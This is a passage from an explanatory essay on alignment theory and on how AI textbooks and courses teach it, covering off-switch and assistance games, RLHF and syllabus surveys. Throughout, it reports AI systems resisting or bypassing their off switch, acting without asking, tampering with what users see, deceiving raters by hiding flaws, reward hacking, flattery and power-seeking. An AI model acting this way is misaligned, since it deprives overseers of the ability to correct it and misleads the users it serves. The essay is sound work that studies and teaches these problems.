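The natural reply is that the programmers should have given the machine some doubt about its own formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, and they list errors in the machine's model as a subject for future work. Carey answers that no machine can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers will use shortcuts, and some will contain mistakes. Carey's argument is stronger, because people want an off switch for exactly the cases in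 which the designers made a mistake. But a machine could have both a hard-coded switch and well-founded doubts.

Neth reaches a similar conclusion from the misleading answers described earlier. If Robbie has good reason to think that Harriet wants the room and the line is bad, she may well want it to ignore a faint "no". With an error rate of 2%, the confident Robbie should still put the chance that she wants the room at about 16% after hearing a no. Since it expects her to gain far more from a room she likes than she would lose from one she dislikes, booking still has a positive expected value. This is alarming unless Robbie's initial beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to write down people's objectives correctly, but Neth argues that it is presumably just as hard to write down the correct prior, meaning the machine's initial beliefs.

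"Just as hard" may be too strong, because a prior need not be exactly right and only has to give reasonable weight to the truth. In the hotel example, the Robbie that is 60% sure Harriet wants the room tolerates an error rate of 31%, and the one that is 90% sure tolerates only 1.2%, so designers can gain some protection by making the machine less sure of itself, though this also makes it less useful. This protection is not a guarantee, and Russell and Norvig want machines that are provably beneficial. Neth thinks that any such proof faces a dilemma. It works under strong assumptions, such as perfect updating of beliefs and perfect access to what people want, but then it may not apply to real machines, and under weaker assumptions it fails. The problem is a practical one, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Even rare failures would matter, because one of them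 could be irreversible.

Another difficulty arises when the machine knows something that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant with code to delete a user's files. The code is written for either an old operating system or a new one, and only the assistant knows which. Only the user knows which system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code runs, the payoffs are as follows; otherwise they are zero.

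| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and to agree on the new one, where the average is +2. This policy gives an average payoff of 1 over all cases. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and waits only when it has new-system code. The best plan therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking a perfectly rational user, even though it wants only what the user wants.

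The obvious remedy is to have the assistant report which code it has. The user could then decide correctly every time, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that a full report always makes deference optimal. A partial report can have the opposite effect, and so can giving the user more information, because either can allow a better joint plan in which the assistant asks less often. This matters for capable systems, which might see more than anyone has time to read and so be able to report only part of it.

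The last objection is about where Robbie's goal comes from. The derivation assumes that Robbie's designers made Harriet's utility its payoff, but nobody writes a goal into a neural network this way. Training adjusts the network until it behaves well on the training tasks, and more than one goal might produce that behaviour. A booking assistant could learn to serve its user or to get the user to say yes, and the two would look alike as long as users said yes only to rooms they wanted. If the network has learned the wrong goal, the theorem doesn't apply to it. Section 16.7 correctly shows why a machine with the right kind of goal would accept correction, but it doesn't explain how to give a trained system that goal.

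### The paperclip game

In the hotel problem, Harriet can only say yes or no. In an assistance game, which Russell and Norvig introduce in section 18.2, the person can also act in ways that teach the machine what she wants. Their example comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which proposes such games as a formal definition of the value alignment problem.

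Harriet and Robbie are making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Harriet knows θ, while Robbie starts out thinking every value equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees what she made and then produces 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each player's payoff is the total worth to Harriet of everything produced.

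If Harriet were working alone, she would make two of whichever item she values more, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. If Robbie expects this and sees her make two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples. This works out poorly if θ is actually 0.49, which means Harriet values the two items almost equally. Her two staples are worth 1.02 and Robbie's 90 are worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, Robbie makes 50 of each and the total is 51. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on Robbie's.

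How close to 0.5 must θ be for this to pay? The table gives the totals.

| Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446. It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554. So Harriet should make one of each when θ is between 0.446 and 0.554.

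Robbie has no reason to change its replies once Harriet adopts this policy. If she makes two staples, Robbie can now infer an average θ of about 0.22, and 90 staples is its best reply to any average below 4/9. If she makes one of each, the average is 0.5 and the best reply is 50 of each. The case of two paperclips mirrors that of two staples. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium. The total, averaged over every value of θ, rises from 69 to about 69.27. It would be only slightly higher, at 69.28, if Robbie could read θ directly.

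Harriet teaches and Robbie learns without being told to, because they share a payoff and only Harriet knows θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment, in which a simulated person steered a robot around a grid to show it which places were valuable. An ordinary expert goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns about little else. The robot learned more from a demonstrator who visited several good places, and across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences it did better on every measure after these demonstrations.

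The equilibrium requires Harriet and Robbie to interpret each other's actions correctly. In another equilibrium, Harriet makes two paperclips to ask for staples, and Robbie understands her. This is slightly worse for both of them, but neither can abandon the code on their own without confusing the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the best pair of policies assumes a degree of coordination that nobody could program into real people.

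Larger games are also hard to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is fully rational. In their larger problems, the person still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching. Theorists are still studying what is possible when the two players must learn to cooperate as they play. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give efficient algorithms that approach a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of their benchmark over many rounds, and prove that doing better is computationally hard.

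### Inferring preferences from choices

When Robbie works out θ from what Harriet makes, it is doing inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of section 22.6. It infers the reward that would explain her behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. The basic method assumes that the person acts efficiently for her own purposes and ignores the machine watching her. The paperclip game shows that this is a poor assumption about anyone who wants to be understood.

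The calculation usually relies on the noisily rational person from the off-switch problem. Suppose a car must infer whether its owner prefers the scenic road or the fast one, and initially assigns each a probability of 50%. If the preferred road is worth 1 unit more than the other and β = 1, the owner takes it 73% of the time. After one scenic trip, the car's probability that the owner prefers the scenic road rises to 73%, and after three in a row it reaches 95%.

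Russell and Norvig warn in their chapter on ethics and safety that it is hard to infer preferences from choices. In this example, the difficulty is that someone has to choose β. If the designer thinks the owner is more reliable and sets β to one third, a single scenic trip raises the car's estimate to 95%, even if the owner just missed a turning. If β is very large, the car learns almost nothing from any number of trips. In the grid experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it assumed a moderately reliable demonstrator. If it assumed a perfect one, many preferences predicted the same route, so the robot couldn't tell them apart.

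That chapter's other warning, that preferences may be inconsistent, is harder to deal with by adjusting a number. Suppose Harriet chooses the seaside over the mountains, the mountains over the city and the city over the seaside. No assignment of utilities fits all three choices, because each place would have to score higher than itself. The machine can only treat one of the choices as a mistake, and Harriet might disagree. With several people, the problem appears even if each is consistent. If a hotel is worth +30 to Harriet and −50 to the colleague who has to share it, Robbie can't determine whether *u* is positive until somebody decides how to weigh one person against the other. The derivation of the off-switch result assumes one *u* and one person at the switch.

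### The relation to post-training

Post-training of language models uses only part of this mathematics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a scoring model learns from people's rankings of answers. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B. The formula describes the same noisily rational person, choosing between two answers instead of between yes and no. A student who has followed the road example already understands how the scoring model learns, and why it goes wrong when raters are careless or disagree.

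The usual method differs in the next step, where it treats these scores as if they were the objective. This is the standard model again, with an objective estimated by a machine instead of written down by a person. In the hotel example, a scoring model that had learned Harriet's average utility would give the booking a score of 10 and doing nothing a score of 0, so a system trained on those scores would book the room. The calculation no longer includes the range from −40 to +60, which was Robbie's whole reason for asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly warns designers that machine learning models which fail to account for uncertainty risk disabling their own off switch.

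Chatbots can learn to ask questions, and to stop when a user tells them to, for the same reason they can learn to be polite: raters score such answers highly. The behaviour may be reliable in practice, but the off-switch theorem gives no reason to expect it, since the theorem is about a machine that asks because the answer could change its estimate of the best action.

Supporters of assistance games regard them as a replacement for this kind of training. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell and Dragan, argue that feedback training creates incentives to deceive. A model scored on a rater's impression can do well by hiding flaws from the rater. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on what the user wants, so a good impression alone doesn't raise it. However, Garber and colleagues cite earlier work in which an assistant in such a game still has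 reason to tamper with what the user sees if the user can't see everything.

The larger obstacle is practical. Laidlaw and colleagues write that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, because complex ones require intractable planning under uncertainty and an accurate model of how people behave. In the paperclip game, Robbie only has to learn one number and choose among three replies, but a language model would need a prior over everything its users might want and a way to update that prior during a conversation.

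## What other widely used AI textbooks say about alignment

Many students learn about AI mainly from books other than Russell and Norvig's, because machine learning and language processing have their own textbooks. Textbooks on deep learning, the study of neural networks with many layers, include *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville (2016), Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), and *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* by Christopher and Hugh Bishop (2024). Kevin Murphy's two volumes of *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2022 and 2023) cover the wider field. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the classic text on its subject. Students of language models can use Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a free online draft. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational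 Agents* (third edition, 2023) is a general introduction like Russell and Norvig's.

| Textbook | Where alignment comes up | Rough length | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville | No section on it | None | None |
| Sutton and Barto | Chapter 17, the last | A few pages | Value alignment, under other names |
| Murphy | End of chapter 1, first volume | A paragraph | Value alignment |
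| Poole and Mackworth | End of the reinforcement learning chapter | A short section | Safety, including badly chosen rewards |
| Prince | Start of chapter 21, the last | A page or so | Value alignment |
| Bishop and Bishop | Chapter on transformers | A few sentences | Post-training |
| Jurafsky and Martin | Chapters 1 and 8 | Two pages, plus much of chapter 8 | Both |

### Deep learning and machine learning

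Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville wrote before anyone had trained a language model on human feedback, so they could hardly have covered alignment in the sense of post-training. They could have covered the value alignment problem, which Russell had described in 2014. Bishop and Bishop finished their book after ChatGPT came out but mention training on human feedback only briefly, as a way to make language models easier to use, so age doesn't fully explain the gap. Both books focus on methods and teach students to minimise a loss function, a number that measures how badly a network is doing. They choose that function on statistical grounds, and neither has a chapter on whether it measures what people want.

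Murphy discusses alignment at the end of the first chapter of his first volume. He warns that it is hard to write a loss function that captures all our preferences, and that a machine may do well on the function while violating a preference we forgot to include. He calls this the alignment problem and reports Russell's proposal that machines should infer the objective from human behaviour, but objects that a machine that copies past behaviour too closely may also copy its biases. The passage covers most of Russell and Norvig's argument in one paragraph, and it comes early enough that a student might read it. The second volume teaches inverse reinforcement learning as one of several ways to imitate an expert.

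Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* covers alignment at greater length. Its last chapter, written with the philosopher Travis LaCroix and also released separately as *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023), opens with the problem of making the objectives of AI systems agree with human values. Prince and LaCroix divide this problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a loss function that matches the true objective, and inner alignment, which means getting a network to pursue that objective in practice. Training can go wrong even when the loss function is right, for example because the training data are unrepresentative.

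The off-switch derivation doesn't cover inner alignment because it takes Robbie's goal as given. Prince and LaCroix explain how a network can end up with the wrong goal, while Russell and Norvig explain why a machine with the right kind of goal would accept correction. A student who has read both books is therefore better prepared than one who has read only one.

Prince also sets three exercises on value alignment. In one, students consider how the usual definition is underspecified. In another, they consider how Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, applies to a loss function that only stands in for what people want. The exercises need no programming, so a lecturer could use them in a discussion class. But most of the chapter covers other subjects, including bias, explainability, privacy, military uses and environmental costs, and Prince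 and LaCroix say they want to start conversations rather than give advice on being more ethical. The chapter is also the last of 21, so a course that follows the book's order will reach it last, if at all.

### Rewards in reinforcement learning

Within machine learning, the standard model is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where the designer specifies a reward and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Sutton and Barto adopt what they call the reward hypothesis, that all goals can be understood as maximising the total of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among three implicit assumptions that the field should reconsider, and questions whether rewards can express every goal. Russell and Norvig object that even when a reward could express the goal perfectly, it is dangerous for the designer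 to write down the wrong reward.

Early in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto warn that designers can get rewards wrong. They advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might take them even if it loses the game. Suppose the designer gives one point for each capture and five for a win. The program then gets 9 points for taking nine pieces and losing, but only 8 for taking three and winning. Raising the reward for a win to 20 makes that win worth 23 points, which fixes the immediate problem. But the program would still earn more points by taking fifteen pieces before winning than by taking three, so it has an incentive to prolong the game.

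Prince and LaCroix also use chess captures to illustrate outer alignment. In all these cases, the solution is to reward winning, which is what the designer really wants. But Russell and Norvig describe a chess machine that might blackmail its opponent because winning is its sole objective. Rewarding winning is safe only if the program can't act outside the game. A student who spends the semester training programs that only move pieces has little reason to suspect that the advice depends on this limit.

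Sutton and Barto return to the subject in their final chapter. They discuss how to design rewards, mention inverse reinforcement learning, and warn that agents can find unexpected and even dangerous ways to obtain reward. Like Russell and Norvig, they cite Norbert Wiener and old stories about wishes granted too literally. They consider it an open challenge to make an agent's goal agree with ours. This discussion comes several hundred pages after the definition of reward and doesn't use the word "alignment." The chapter's only exercise is about another topic.

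Michael Hahsler of Southern Methodist University devotes a lecture, *Reward Engineering*, to the section on designing rewards in Sutton and Barto's textbook. He adds material from other sources on inverse reinforcement learning and the alignment of language models. The textbook could not have covered the alignment of language models because it dates from 2018, before reinforcement learning became a standard tool for training them.

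Poole and Mackworth changed their book much as Russell and Norvig did. In *Retrospect and Prospect*, the last chapter of their second edition, they wrote that they could only "skim the surface" of some of the social and ethical issues. For the third edition, they added a chapter on the social impact of AI and a section on it in each of the other chapters. They say the section in the reinforcement learning chapter is based on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The paper describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only cleaning, and another that closes its eyes because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. It also discusses how a robot can explore safely, how it copes with conditions unlike its training, and how people can supervise it when they have little time to check its work.

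This arrangement has an advantage over a single closing chapter on ethics, because a student learns how an agent maximises reward and then, in the same chapter, how that can go wrong. But a section labelled "social impact" at the end of a technical chapter looks optional.

### Two definitions in one textbook

The meaning of "alignment" has changed between drafts of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. In a chapter on post-training, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) defined model alignment for large language models (LLMs) as "methods designed to adjust LLMs to better align them to human needs". Those needs were for models to be helpful and to do no harm. They described two methods. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, developers train it on ranked answers, as in reinforcement learning from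 human feedback. They called a model that had not yet been aligned by either method a base model.

By this definition, alignment is a stage of training, and a model counts as aligned once it has completed that stage. Lecturers have adopted this usage. In *Post-training*, their slides for a natural language processing course at Boston University, Mueller and Gao (2026) write that this training "aligns" a model, meaning that it makes the model more helpful or better at following instructions.

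In August 2026 Jurafsky and Martin released a new first chapter with a section called "Safety and Alignment". They define alignment as making language models harmless by having them behave "in ways that align with human needs and values", and give "value alignment" as another name. Under this definition, alignment is a goal that a model may or may not meet, however it was trained. They call the concept very underspecified and ask whose needs and values it refers to and what happens when values conflict. Ten pages earlier, they still use "preference alignment" in the older sense, as the name of a training stage.

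This textbook added the older, broader definition of alignment after the training sense, and it now includes both. The two senses start from the same problem. In the 2025 draft, Jurafsky and Martin explained that models need more training because the objective of predicting words is misaligned with what people need from them. This is an instance of the value alignment problem, with word prediction as the wrong objective.

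### What students learn from each sense

Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a real preference dataset that shows how much the two senses can differ. Someone asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, since tomatoes are fruits. The rejected answer is just "Yes". In the preferred answer, the model says it does not know, then claims that in the US all processed foods sold in bottles are called smoothies. Both answers are bad. Jurafsky and Martin comment that many preferred answers in such data are not very good, but that training on them seems to help as long as they are better than the rejected ones.

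Students learn from this that training works from comparisons and can improve a model even when the examples are poor. A student who has only studied alignment as agreement with human values would not know this, and might imagine that developers write down a list of values and install it. But someone who knows only the procedure could train a model to favour the ketchup answer, see its score go up, and call the model better aligned. The procedure does not include checking whether the comparisons measure what users want, so someone has to check that separately.

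Jurafsky and Martin introduce Goodhart's law in their first chapter's section on evaluation, where the measure is the number of words that a machine translation shares with a human one. Suppose the human version is "the bridge is not safe for heavy lorries". A machine translation that leaves out "not" matches seven of the eight words, while "heavy trucks should not use this bridge" matches only three. A developer who tunes the system to this measure would favour the first translation, even though it wrongly says the bridge is safe. Jurafsky and Martin do not apply the law to preference scores, which also stand in for something else. Prince's exercise on Goodhart's law asks students to make almost exactly that connection.

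Jurafsky and Martin's section on safety and alignment mostly surveys harms. They describe users who become emotionally dependent on chatbots or lose skills by relying on them, models that flatter or discriminate, fraud and cyber attacks, energy use, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth. They cover existential risk in one sentence, writing that sufficiently advanced language models may pursue goals of their own that conflict with human interests. They don't explain where such goals would come from or why a machine would resist correction. A first-time reader could reasonably conclude that existential risk is the least important item on the list.

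The 2025 chapter covered this differently, but in no more depth. It opened with a line from Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut threatens to disconnect the computer Hal. Jurafsky and Martin explained that Hal becomes paranoid and tries to kill the crew, and that language models have no such mental health problems but can still produce dangerous, false or abusive text. Russell argues that a fixed objective is enough to make a machine resist disconnection, so the reassurance about paranoia misses his point.

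One exercise in the new chapter does draw on the alignment section. Students ask a model a question, insist that its answer was wrong whether or not it was, see whether it changes its answer, and design a way to measure how often this happens. This is a good exercise because anyone with a chatbot can do it in minutes. A lecturer could extend it by asking why a model would behave this way. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a model trained on their judgements has learned to agree, and the students have found an example of a model trained on the wrong objective.

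Jurafsky and Martin say that many of these harms are worse for agents, which are language models that can act by calling other programs. Russell's argument also applies most directly to agents, because they can do more than produce text. On the book's web page, Jurafsky and Martin list a chapter on agents as not yet written and one on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as about half done.

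The double meaning also makes it harder to measure what students know. In a survey, computer science students who have implemented preference training will say they have heard of alignment, and so will those who have read Russell and Norvig's first chapter. To tell the two groups apart, the survey would need to include a question about what could go wrong with a fixed objective.

### Books written for alignment courses

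The fullest textbook on safety is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It treats safety as a problem for society as well as for machine learning, and draws on engineering and economics. The opening chapter sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, competitive races between companies or countries, accidents in organisations, and rogue AIs. Only the section on rogue AIs, about eleven of the chapter's fifty pages, is mainly about alignment. That section covers systems that exploit a flawed measure of success, systems whose goals drift over time, and systems that seek power or deceive people.

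The book is more useful on whose values a machine should serve, a question the other textbooks mostly raise without answering. *Join the AISES course* lists a chapter on beneficial AI with sections on law, fairness, wellbeing, preferences, happiness, social welfare functions and moral uncertainty. A social welfare function is a rule for combining several people's utilities into one score. Suppose one plan gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. Adding the utilities favors the first plan, 11 to 9, but counting only the worse-off person's utility favors the second, 4 to 1.

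LaCroix's textbook *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025) introduces the subject to philosophy students. LaCroix compares alignment to the principal-agent problem in economics, which is how to get an agent to act for someone else when the two have different aims and information. This comparison makes alignment accessible to students who will never train a network, though they are not the computer science students Russell and Norvig hoped to reach.

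The most detailed recent text on the procedure is Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in print in 2026. Lambert includes a chapter on where the idea of measuring preferences came from, and argues that people who use these tools often make assumptions about them that do not hold in practice. He also discusses pluralistic alignment, which attempts to serve populations whose values differ. In *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert writes that the core of modern post-training "was also born in the alignment field". Researchers worked on learning from preferences in general until about 2018, then spent several years applying it to language models, and have built on the example of ChatGPT since 2023. This history explains how "alignment" came to have both meanings. People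 who worried about machines with the wrong objective developed a technique, and it was still called alignment when others adopted it to make products more helpful.

None of this shows that many students read these books for credit. Hendrycks offers the textbook free online, in print and as an audiobook, but the website names no university that teaches from it. The website also advertises a free online course on Coursera, an abridged and updated version of the book. Its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance. The chapter on whose values a machine should serve has no module of its own.

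## What introductory AI courses assign and teach

Lecturers who use Russell and Norvig's book choose which of its thousand pages to assign. Their syllabuses list these readings, along with lecture topics and sometimes homework and exam dates.

The evidence below comes from introductory AI courses at sixteen universities, fifteen in the United States and one in China, that ran between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. The courses were found through web searches for public pages, so the sample leaves out lecturers who post their material behind a university login, as well as most of the world. A syllabus may also differ from what was taught. A lecturer may spend ten minutes on badly chosen rewards under the heading "Reinforcement Learning", or list a lecture on ethics and then run out of time for it. The sample can show how much practice varies, but it can't be used to estimate percentages for all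 courses, let alone all students.

### Books and editions

At least eleven of the sixteen courses use Russell and Norvig's book, but not all of them require it. The fourth edition is optional in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *CS540* (2025). A spring 2026 syllabus for San José State University's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* requires it. That autumn, one section of the course required it and another made it optional.

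Some well-known courses have no required book. Students in Stanford's *CS221* (2025) and *CS221* (2026) can learn everything from the lecture notes and homework. In 2018, two years before the fourth edition of Russell's textbook, lecturers at Berkeley, his own university, recommended the book only to students who wanted to read more, and warned on edX that the course did not necessarily follow it.

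The University of Illinois' *Lectures and Daily Quizzes* (2026) lists optional readings from Poole and Mackworth's textbook. The slides, quizzes and programming assignments cover all the required material, so students can skip the book's sections on social impact unless the lecturer includes the topic in the slides.

The edition matters because only the fourth argues against fixed objectives in its first chapter. Gildea (2026) requires the fourth edition at the University of Rochester, and the University of Oklahoma (2026) recommends it. It is also the textbook for Moretti's (2026) *SCIS 432* at Spelman College and for *CSCI 4150 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

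Arizona State University's *CSE471 syllabus* (2026), however, still requires the third edition, from 2009, though it also allows the second, from 2003, or the fourth. The University of North Texas, or UNT (2026), lists the fourth edition as its main text but accepts the third, and its calendar uses the third edition's chapter numbers.

Rutgers also seems to follow the old numbering. *CS 440* (2026) assigns section 18.7 for neural networks, which is where the third edition covers them. In the US version of the fourth edition, chapter 18 covers decisions involving several agents and introduces assistance games, so a student who looked up the neural network reading in the current book would find that material instead.

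Three of the eleven courses still follow the 2009 edition in whole or part, six years after its replacement. Cost may be one reason, since old copies are cheap. Another is that the chapters on search and logic have changed little, so a lecturer who already has slides has little reason to update them for the new edition.

### The chapters students read

The easiest way to introduce students to value alignment is to assign chapter 1, but some lecturers skip it. Gildea's schedule at Rochester, for example, opens with problem solving and a reading from chapter 3. The course uses the edition that discusses beneficial machines, but students who follow the schedule start reading well past that page.

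The *Tentative Course Schedule* (2025) for an introductory course at the University of California, Davis, assigns chapter 1 for two early lectures. The first introduces the class, and the title of the other, "AI Traditions", fits the chapter's history of the field better than its argument about objectives. The schedule doesn't specify the edition of the textbook.

Whether a syllabus that lists "Chapter 1" includes Russell and Norvig's case against the standard model depends on the edition of their textbook. Students in Rutgers' *CS 440* (2025) read chapters 1 and 2 in the first week. Later in the term, they read sections 14.1 to 14.3 for conditional independence. The fourth edition covers hidden Markov models in those sections, which again suggests that the course uses the third edition, whose first chapter barely mentions risk.

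Carnegie Mellon University assigns the most alignment reading in the sample. The fall 2025 page for its course 15-281, *Artificial Intelligence: Representation and Problem Solving*, lists chapter 1 with the first lecture. The second-to-last lecture, on game theory, comes with section 18.2, which includes assistance games. The last lecture, "Ethics and Human Compatible AI", is named partly after Russell's book for general readers. Its readings are section 16.7, on unknown preferences and the off switch, and the first three sections of the chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety.

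The readings on reinforcement learning stop at section 22.4.3, so students miss inverse reinforcement learning in section 22.6. The readings still include five of the six places where the fourth edition discusses alignment. The off-switch derivation needs integration, which students must have taken or be taking that term.

The timing is less favourable. The lecture on human-compatible AI was the last of 24, on 4 December, and the final programming project and final online homework, both assigned in November, were due at ten that night. No homework could follow the lecture, so students didn't have to work through the off-switch integrals for a mark unless the final exam, worth 30% of the grade, included a question on them. The only other graded work left was the in-class polls, which give credit for any answer, right or wrong.

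### Alignment in lectures

Lecturers can teach alignment without assigning any reading on it. The table compares courses at seven of the universities.

| Course | Russell and Norvig's book | Ethics, safety or alignment among the listed topics |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | Fourth edition | Last lecture, on ethics and human-compatible AI |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Fourth edition, optional | Ethics of AI |
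| Stanford, autumn 2025 | Not required | A lecture and a homework on AI and society |
| Stanford, spring 2026 | Not required | None, apart from "Future of AI" in the last lecture |
| University of Oklahoma | Fourth edition, recommended | "Ethical AI and Trustworthy AI" |
| San José State University | Fourth edition, required or optional | None |
| Moretti, Spelman | Fourth edition | None |
| RPI | Fourth edition | None |

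The University of Wisconsin–Madison's course "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" includes a lecture on alignment, although the course objectives don't suggest one. *Ethics and Trust in AI, continued* (2025), a set of slides from the last week of term, defines alignment as making sure that the machine works towards our goals. Its example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

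The lecture then covers post-training and how it can go wrong, using OpenAI's GPT-4o flattering its users as an example. It also covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly much more broadly, and discusses what would happen if AI systems became the best AI researchers. Students therefore learn about both senses of "alignment" in one lecture, with examples that are newer than the textbook.

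One slide describes AI systems as "grown rather than built". This weakens Russell and Norvig's reassurance in chapter 1 that machines could take control only through a design failure, since there may be no single faulty decision to find. The lecture goes further than the textbook in explaining how a machine might acquire a bad objective, but it leaves out the textbook's remedy, a machine that is uncertain about what people want.

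The fifty-minute class also covered memorisation and copyright. The last homework was due the next day, and the final exam, worth 15% of the grade, was five days later. At the time of the lecture, 34% of students had filled in their course evaluations. The instructors had promised to publish a list of topics excluded from the exam if more than half did, and to exclude more topics if over 70% did.

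*Ethics and responsibility*, a 2023 set of slides for Stanford's introductory AI course, illustrates the value alignment problem in two of its thirty slides. One describes a reinforcement learning agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, so it circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over. The other is about whether clicks are a good objective for an internet company, given that people's reflexive clicks are a poor guide to their long-term goals. The remaining slides cover fairness, security, disinformation, jobs and the ownership of training data.

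In autumn 2025, Percy Liang taught the course with new lectures on language models, AI and society, and AI supply chains. The last of eight homeworks was called "Society". Homework on the subject is unusual in the sample, though the schedule doesn't show whether the questions were about alignment. The exam took place in the same week as the lecture on society, before the homework came out.

When other instructors taught the course in spring 2026, it no longer included the lecture or the homework on society. The new schedule had lectures on factor graphs and beam search, and the last homework was on logic. Two Stanford students who took the course in the same academic year could therefore have had quite different exposure to the subject. Materials from a single term mostly reflect the interests of that term's instructors.

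Other courses teach only algorithms. *CSE150B* (Gao, 2026), at the University of California, San Diego, lists ten weeks of search, sequential decisions, reinforcement learning and constraint solving. Students' homework is to write programs for a grid world, the number puzzle 2048, blackjack, Gomoku (a five-in-a-row board game) and Sudoku. The rules of each game define success, so students never have to choose an objective or discover that they chose the wrong one. A lecturer could easily change that by asking students to alter the reward in 2048 and describe what the program does next.

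San José State's eight learning outcomes include finding solutions with a standard search algorithm and implementing at least one machine learning algorithm, but none covers ethics or objectives. *CS 1571 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025), taught in China at a joint institute of Sichuan University and the University of Pittsburgh, has a similar emphasis, covering search, logic, planning, uncertainty and machine learning. The description of the University of Washington's *CSE 415* (2026) does include ethics, at the end of a list of techniques.

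At least two of the sixteen courses, Carnegie Mellon's and Wisconsin's, devote part of a lecture to alignment, both in the last days of teaching.

### Published studies of syllabuses

Education researchers have examined syllabuses more systematically, but they have mostly looked for ethics content. For *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) started with three courses at their own university and searched a public registry of 335 technology ethics courses for more. They confirmed sixteen as relevant and have so far mapped six in depth, recording the technical systems, social harms and professional skills in each.

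All six courses covered harms such as bias, privacy risks, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. This was almost guaranteed, because Zare and colleagues included only courses that dealt with social impacts. Their more informative finding is that some courses traced these harms to choices about data, models or evaluation, while others criticised platforms without explaining how the harms arise.

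A warning about fixed objectives is useful to an engineer only if it explains the mechanism, so the same test would suit alignment teaching. Zare and colleagues did not apply it to that topic. Value alignment is not among the harms they name, and they use "alignment" to mean the fit between parts of a curriculum, so anyone who finds their study by searching for that word might easily misread it.

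Zare and colleagues write that degrees tend to teach ethics apart from technical material, citing earlier work, including a 2019 paper by Saltz and colleagues on ethics in machine learning courses and a 2020 analysis of technology ethics syllabuses by Fiesler, Garrett and Beard. The courses in the sample above partly fit that description, since they teach ethics within the technical course but in a separate lecture.

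Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, collected 24 syllabuses from 16 American institutions. They had a language model score each syllabus from 0 to 3 on twenty criteria they had written, in the roles of an instructor, a department chair, an internal reviewer and an external reviewer. The criteria cover inclusive teaching and the treatment of fairness, such as whether a course connects its learning outcomes to algorithmic fairness, and none gives credit for teaching value alignment.

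Eighteen of the 24 courses in Andrews and colleagues' sample were for graduate students, and eight came from outside computer science departments. They searched for courses about fairness and ethics, so their figures don't describe ordinary AI courses, but they suggest that undergraduates who want a course on fairness or ethics may have few to choose from.

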